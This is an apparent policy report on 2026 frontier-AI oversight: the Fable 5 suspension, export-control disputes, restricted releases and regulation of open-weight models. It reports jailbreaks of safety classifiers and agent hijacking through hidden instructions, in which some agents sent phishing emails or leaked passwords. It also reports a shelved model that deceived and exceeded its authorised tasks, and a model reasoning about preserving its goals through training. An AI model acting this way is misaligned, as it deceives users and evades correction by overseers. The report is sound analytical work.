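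Anthropic first replied that same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had reviewed a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over one this narrow would stop new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but wanted a law that set a fair and open procedure for doing so.

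Over the next two weeks Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small, older Haiku 4.5. This is the marginal-risk argument that Kapoor and colleagues made about open models, applied to a closed one.

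The argument is strong for the reported flaws. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so the government could repeat them. The government's concern is still understandable, because only safeguards separated a public product from Mythos 5. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of request would have given millions of people a model that Anthropic had thought fit only for selected defenders. A small bypass could be an early sign of a larger one, although Anthropic reported that no tester had found a jailbreak that broad.

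The disagreement was partly about what counts as a failure. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique had reached only this safety margin. An official who knew only that a safeguard had been bypassed might reasonably have thought the problem was more serious.

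Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists had a higher opinion of the old safeguards than its secretary, who had treated them as an emergency.

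To avoid a similar dispute, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures. It would score higher on effort, since it involved little more than a request to fix a program. A shared scale would have helped both sides discuss the jailbreak's severity more precisely in June, but it would not have settled who had the final say.

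Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. These promises could improve safety more than the 19-day shutdown did. But Anthropic made them while it needed the department's permission to sell its best product, so they are poor evidence of what companies would offer voluntarily.

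### Whether access is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent these letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

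The department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits the letter well. The regulation applies to certain countries, but the letter also covered people from elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant or a Japanese student. The law normally requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked the department whether it had skipped these steps.

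A more basic question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export, but a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

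The department's best reply is that selling access may gradually give away part of what Fable can do, through distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules treat a similar case differently. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, while supplying the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make supplying the software an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make selling access one either.

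Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. The department can use the same legal theory again unless a court or Congress rejects it.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in February. Adam Thierer said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The public evidence doesn't rule this out, but the government soon asked Anthropic's main competitor for restrictions too.

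### The limits on GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the talks said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

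OpenAI's own rules had not required such limits. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged it to be below the company's "critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI had also reportedly spent 700,000 chip-hours trying to break its own safeguards (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company and the government were evidently using different standards, and only OpenAI's were public.

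The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said it told the government whom it wanted to include and received feedback. But Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, which sounds more like a permission system. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

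OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical skills "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The short delay may have been worthwhile if the changes improved safety, but nobody outside the talks can tell without a list of them.

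### The unpublished framework

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that administration officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source said the White House would control access through its new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, and that future limited releases would need explicit approval for each partner. The executive order gives the clearinghouse a much smaller role, which is to coordinate repairs.

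A White House official denied CNBC's claim about future releases, telling the network that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The claim and the denial both appear in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report. The denial matches the text of the order but is hard to reconcile with the fact that Lutnick approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 in June. CNBC's claim about future releases has weaker support than the June approval, since it relies on anonymous sources describing a system that was only just starting.

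The framework the order called for could have cleared this up. An official confirmed that the administration had finished it by the 1 August deadline but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House didn't publish it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

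It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has a copy and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing matters for safety because UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release. If companies are barred from showing unreleased models to foreign institutes, they lose some of their most experienced outside testers.

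The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and an adversary could learn which methods of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. But the government could publish the procedure, including who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it, without revealing any test questions.

### Voluntary review or licensing

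Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In June, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school had told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

The description was literally true for Anthropic in June, when the company needed a government licence to let foreigners use two of its models and Lutnick decided who was exempt. OpenAI received only a request, but in its circumstances a request can work much like an order. The company had just seen the Commerce Department force its main competitor's best models offline, and it had good reason to think that refusing might lead to a similar letter.

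"De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened in June and early July, but for later releases it is a reasonable suspicion without much public evidence. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had used the same division in June, before the government intervened, so the limits on Mythos 5.1 don't prove that officials had demanded them. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also can't tell whether a company could have gone ahead against the government's advice.

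Companies may be worse off in one respect than under formal licensing. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Under a voluntary scheme, there may be no official decision to appeal against, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. An administration could favour a friendly company or delay an unfriendly one without the public or a judge finding out.

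Critics disagreed about whether the order did too much or too little. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provides the basis for workable regulation but should have been mandatory. Congress could answer both objections with a law that makes the review mandatory and limits what officials may demand. Anthropic asked for such rules after the shutdown, although large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors find expensive.

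Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposed two changes that could be made without waiting for Congress. The NSA director currently helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. She also wants published criteria for trusted partners. This would take more time and money, but a utility that was refused access would know what to improve.

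### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI decided for its own reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model had problems with deception and with staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

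A benchmark of cyber skills isn't designed to find such faults. A model could be only moderately good at hacking and still mislead its users or take actions they had not approved. OpenAI's tests therefore covered faults that the government's review, as described in the order, did not. The decision also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its competitors kept releasing models. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop a commercial release on safety grounds without an outside order.

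But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and could decide by itself when a model was good enough. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Customers had to trust that the new model met the requirements the old one had failed. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where a tendency to exceed its instructions could do damage too.

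### What the review reaches

The government's review is best suited to testing the cyber skills of new models from American companies that agree to take part. The NSA knows more than most companies about how states attack networks, so its testers may recognise dangers that a developer would miss. Even for cyber skills, the review depends on the time and staff available. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. He wants the government to use the full 30 days and the framework to state how developers must act on the findings.

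*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O’Brien) includes comments from Bearman and several colleagues. Bearman also recommends testing whether models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or could carry out AI research without human help. Companies may submit information about these abilities to CAISI under separate agreements, but under the order only cyber skills determine whether a model is covered, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

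Joe O'Brien, a colleague of Bearman's, wants the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release. The order leaves some room for this, because developers can ask about any model "under development". But the 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners, and a model that a company keeps for its own research has no such release. Even Mythos Preview had been in use by Anthropic and some partners for several weeks before the public learned of it.

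Another gap is that the scheme is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. After June, a large American company might not dare to refuse, but a Chinese developer has much less to fear from Washington and an obvious reason not to give the NSA its best model. The Congressional Research Service warns that too narrow a definition of covered models or too short a review would also let dangers through.

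In mid-July, about a week after GPT-5.6 reached the public, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that the United States would lose the race if it slowed its own companies while others ignored its rules. Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at hacking, so his warning was premature in that area. But before the end of the month anyone could download the model's weights, and a letter from the Commerce Department could not stop people from using them.

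## July to December 2026: attempts to limit open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, The Decoder reported. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed export controls and other limits were partly meant as retaliation. The software industry campaigned against a ban, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

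### Why publication is final

A developer cannot disable downloaded model weights the way a software company can disable a subscription product, because the weights work without contacting the developer's servers. An office with a one-gigabit connection can download Kimi K3 in a little over three hours, so withdrawing the model the morning after its release would be too late to stop others from using it.

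Licences do little to prevent the misuse of open-weight models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. TechInformed reported that Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. A custom licence lets the developer sue a company that breaks its terms, but it will not deter someone willing to break into a hospital's network.

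Before a model's weights are published, a government can try to influence the developer's decision. Afterwards, it can act only on the other things a user needs. Most users of the largest models rent machines or pay a hosting company, which can check its customers and refuse requests. A government also decides what its own agencies buy, and it can prosecute harmful use whichever model the offender chose. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

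### Purchasing bans and blacklists

A government has the most freedom over its own purchases. Texas banned DeepSeek from state employees' devices in January 2025, within days of R1's release. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. These bans cost little, raise few constitutional problems, and protect agencies from a model that may be insecure. They don't cover private users, and they can be hard to apply because a contractor can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it as part of a product with an American name.

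Trade blacklists have a longer record. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company had helped to modernise China's military. American suppliers have since needed a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The listing did not stop Americans from downloading Z.ai's models, nor did it cripple the company. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, and it published GLM-5.3 in August. It might have done even better with unrestricted access to American chips.

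Financial sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes sanctions as "on the table", discusses liability for companies that host Chinese models, and mentions a letter on the issue from more than 230 firms and organisations. Sanctions might not cover the weights themselves, because the emergency law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials" and it is unclear whether a file of weights qualifies. Downloading a free model also involves no payment to the developer that sanctions could block.

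Liability for hosts would probably have a larger effect. Many American hosts would drop Chinese models rather than risk a lawsuit for a thin margin. Small companies that can't run a trillion-weight model would lose access or send their data to a host abroad. Attackers could also use foreign hosts, and American hosts would no longer be able to notice them.

Sharma compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecommunications: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." If that is right, banning the weights is the wrong target. A university that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines depends very little on Moonshot, but a ministry that also buys Chinese cloud services, chips and maintenance could find it very hard to switch suppliers.

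### Export controls

American export rules generally exempt technology that is publicly available. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first rule controlling the export of model weights, which also exempted published models. A developer would have needed permission to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer, but could have published them without it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

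A simpler difficulty is that Chinese models aren't American exports. The Commerce Department could perhaps forbid American sites such as Hugging Face to pass them on to foreigners, but the same files would still be on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China. Controls on American open-weight models would have more effect, because their developers have to obey US law, but such controls would also leave Chinese developers without American competition in open-weight models.

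Just Security published an argument that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, by the law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2026), also opposes such controls and argues that the firms that provide access to models are often better placed to act. That is true when customers use a host, but not when a criminal group runs a model on its own machines.

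Chips are the most promising target for export controls, since nobody can copy them for free. But chip controls mostly affect how soon a developer can train its next model. They do much less to limit the use of a model that is already public, because an attacker can rent the few machines needed almost anywhere.

### Licences and the First Amendment

Congress could instead require American developers to get a licence before publishing a powerful model. This would act at the right moment, before the developer loses control of the model, but it might be unconstitutional. US courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government makes people ask permission before they speak, so a court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear, and that any licensing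 system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

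Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas nobody wrote Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights and nobody can read them. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their work, which looks much like scientific communication. A court could also treat publication as speech and still allow limits on what the file does, as a third appeals court did in 2001 with a program for copying DVDs.

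Vagle's advice is sensible because it doesn't depend on the outcome. The Supreme Court set out basic protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and prove that the refusal was justified, and the court had to rule promptly. For models, an agency that wanted to stop a release would have a short time to test the weights and would then have to convince a judge. The procedure would also help with the complaint that the voluntary review of 2026 gives companies no official decision to appeal.

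A ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise the question of whether Americans have a right to receive them. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, because people have a right to receive such material. The government would probably cite the court's 2025 decision upholding a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But that decision relied mainly on the app's collection of data about Americans, and a model running on a user's own computer doesn't have to send its developer any data.

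None of these measures binds developers in Beijing, including Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight models of 2026. An American licence would apply to OpenAI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

### China's draft controls

China's government can influence those two companies' decisions. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register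 the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption and the simplified licence seem to treat past and future releases differently. Kimi K3 was public before the draft, so the exemption would cover it. A stronger successor would not yet be public, so if it used a listed technology, its developer might have to apply for a licence before releasing it. The Chinese state could then stop the leading open-weight developers from publishing a model, a power the United States lacks.

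Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the Chinese draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to their models abroad even if the state stopped them from publishing weights. This might suit a company that wants more of the income that other companies now earn by hosting its models.

Beijing had signalled both openness and control for months. Many people took President Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai as an endorsement of open models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that it also called for "security and controllability". Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control. The draft is consistent with that, since its open-source provisions are generous but the ministry could narrow them as models become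 more dangerous or more valuable. Little changed at first, as Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft.

### Countries that depend on open weights

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, connects the future of open-weight models with "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to use AI without another country's permission. Few governments can afford to train a frontier model. According to a piece in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will instead build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. The piece argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, these users would turn to Chinese models and China would barely slow down.

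Foreign users of China's open models may not have secure access to them. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models but "is making clear that it can". She thinks a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

After a cut-off, people could keep using the models they already have. A health ministry that had translated its records with Kimi K3 could go on doing so for years, but it would not get the next model and would fall steadily further behind. This matters little for translation but a great deal for defence against hackers, who would have newer tools. The ministry could switch to an American open-weight model, but on Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best of those trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days. Public projects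 such as Apertus are a more dependable source, but their models are much weaker.

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can therefore keep running that model even if others try to cut off its access, but it isn't guaranteed new models unless several countries keep publishing them.

### Evidence of harm

By late 2026 the evidence that open-weight models could help attackers was far better than in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues had found the added risk to be low. In experiments by Ament and colleagues, for example, GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox releases that Mozilla issued between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attempt took 12. No company that served the model, including Z.ai, stopped the work, although Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise.

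Each attack cost about $1,000, but the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials. A beginner therefore couldn't have expected the same result for $1,000, though an organised group could have by spreading the initial cost over many attacks. Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

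In other tests, GLM-5.3 was also capable but not reliable. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security, found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

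Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the techniques, so the comparison may favor Claude. The GLM-5.3 result is easier to accept because anyone can repeat the test on the published weights.

There is less evidence from real attacks. In August Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency said the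 attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

The British report is the best public evidence that attackers use open-weight models in practice, but it doesn't show how many attacks depended on them. Attackers who buy stolen access to a closed model might get better results, at least until the company notices. Without open-weight models, some of these attacks would still have happened, using resold accounts or older tools. Open-weight models probably do add harm, given how many attackers want something cheap that no company monitors, but nobody has measured how much.

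### Evidence of benefit

Defenders use the same skills. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it rated critical or high, according to Axios. This is weak evidence because Z.ai was counting its own models' successes, and some of the flaws may still need fixing. But Ament and colleagues' work did lead to a fix. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which they reported to Mozilla and which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, which shortens the time in which attackers can exploit a published fix.

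The Business Software Alliance, whose members are software companies that would gain from cheap models, emphasised the lower cost of open-weight models. Its claim is broadly right, but not for every model. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks. A low price per token doesn't help much if a model needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. Users with steady work and their own machines probably save the most.

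Open weights also protect users if a supplier or government cuts off access. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access for 19 days, while anyone with a downloaded model could keep using it. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the government's reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable models are available elsewhere. The availability of other models may have contributed to the reversal, but the department withdrew the controls only after Anthropic had added safeguards.

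The evidence that the shutdown pushed customers toward open models is weak. Open-weight models were "surging in popularity" in the United States and elsewhere by October, according to Vagle, but their growth had started long before. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 four days into the shutdown, so a rise in the use of open models that month could reflect a better product. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening, which was much easier than setting up a trillion-weight model. Showing an effect would require following individual customers before and after 12 June. The shutdown more likely led companies to keep an open model in reserve than to abandon closed ones.

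### What testers can do after release

Open weights let a government test a foreign company's model without asking. CAISI had assessed at least six such releases or groups of releases by September 2026:

| Model | CAISI's assessment | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model, but behind the US leaders |
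| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Far behind the leaders in hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The open-weight model most capable in cyber tasks |

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The DeepSeek models did worse on safety than on ability. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some of the R1-0528 agents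 sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords.

The announcement was partly an advertisement, since it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published good results for a Chinese model, reporting in July that none of 31 public hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones.

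GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated bad intention. UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3. Both models seem to have learned to recognise malicious wording better than harmful tasks.

Testers can treat a published model's resistance to hijacking as lasting, but should treat its refusals as temporary. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on a company server wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove that protection. Refusals, however, restrict whoever holds the weights, so the people they are meant to stop will remove them.

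The time taken to publish assessments has varied a good deal. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, which was early enough to advise against publication. But it was preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

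Independent researchers can look for problems that governments don't test for. On 15 October Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo examined the model's written reasoning and found that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, how its behaviour during training would affect later models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be trying to preserve goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model that behaved well only to avoid being changed would be difficult to correct.

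The finding is about occasional passages of text, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its answer. Still, other researchers can run the model and look for more examples. They couldn't do this nearly as well with Claude, because Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. But they would need Z.ai's training records to learn where the habit came from.

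Testing after release can help hosts decide which models need closer monitoring, alert buyers to security problems and help software developers judge how fast they must deliver fixes, but it can't correct the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel concluded in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that existing rules were not equipped for the risks of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press accepts that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. Open-weight developers would have to do most of this safety work before publication.

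### Safeguards built in before publication

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering the pretraining data keeps knowledge of biological weapons out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with dangerous biology removed. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

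The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose defences were added after training. An attacker with enough suitable text and patience could presumably still succeed, but someone who has collected 300 million tokens on biological threats already has much of the knowledge the filter is meant to withhold.

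The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Almost every agent can search the web, and may therefore recover some of what the filter removed. Filtering works best against information that is hard to find elsewhere.

Later work has tried to make filtering more precise. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering with a classifier cut a model's above-chance score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by a third, without a clear loss of useful abilities. Because filters inevitably miss some documents, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to concentrate dangerous knowledge in particular weights during training, so that the developer can then delete those weights. In tests on small models, restoring the knowledge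 took seven times as many training steps as it did when a common method was used to remove it after training. It is uncertain how well this would work on a model thousands of times larger.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI filtered dangerous material on biological and other weapons out of the model's pretraining data. Filtering costs little compared with training and probably loses the developer few customers, since hardly any business needs detailed knowledge of pathogens.

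Filtering works much less well for hacking. Knowledge of how to attack software overlaps almost completely with knowledge of how to write and repair it, so a filter strict enough to remove the first would also ruin a programming model. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 in cyber skills because customers want them for defence. A developer can publish a useful model that lacks the most dangerous biological knowledge, but with cyber skills it has to choose between publishing the ability, making the model worse at programming, and keeping the weights private.

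## What each route must disclose as of December 2026

Developers can't take back weights once they publish them, so what they must disclose beforehand matters a great deal. Four laws contain most of the disclosure rules for both open and closed developers. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention.

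### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission can apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

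A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta refused to sign. The reports go to regulators, so the Commission may know about incidents that the public never hears of.

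Open-source developers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation and the information for other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. This exemption covers Apertus, which took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A licence like Llama's, which requires very large companies to ask permission, doesn't qualify for it under the Commission's guidelines. The exemption doesn't apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as a closed company.

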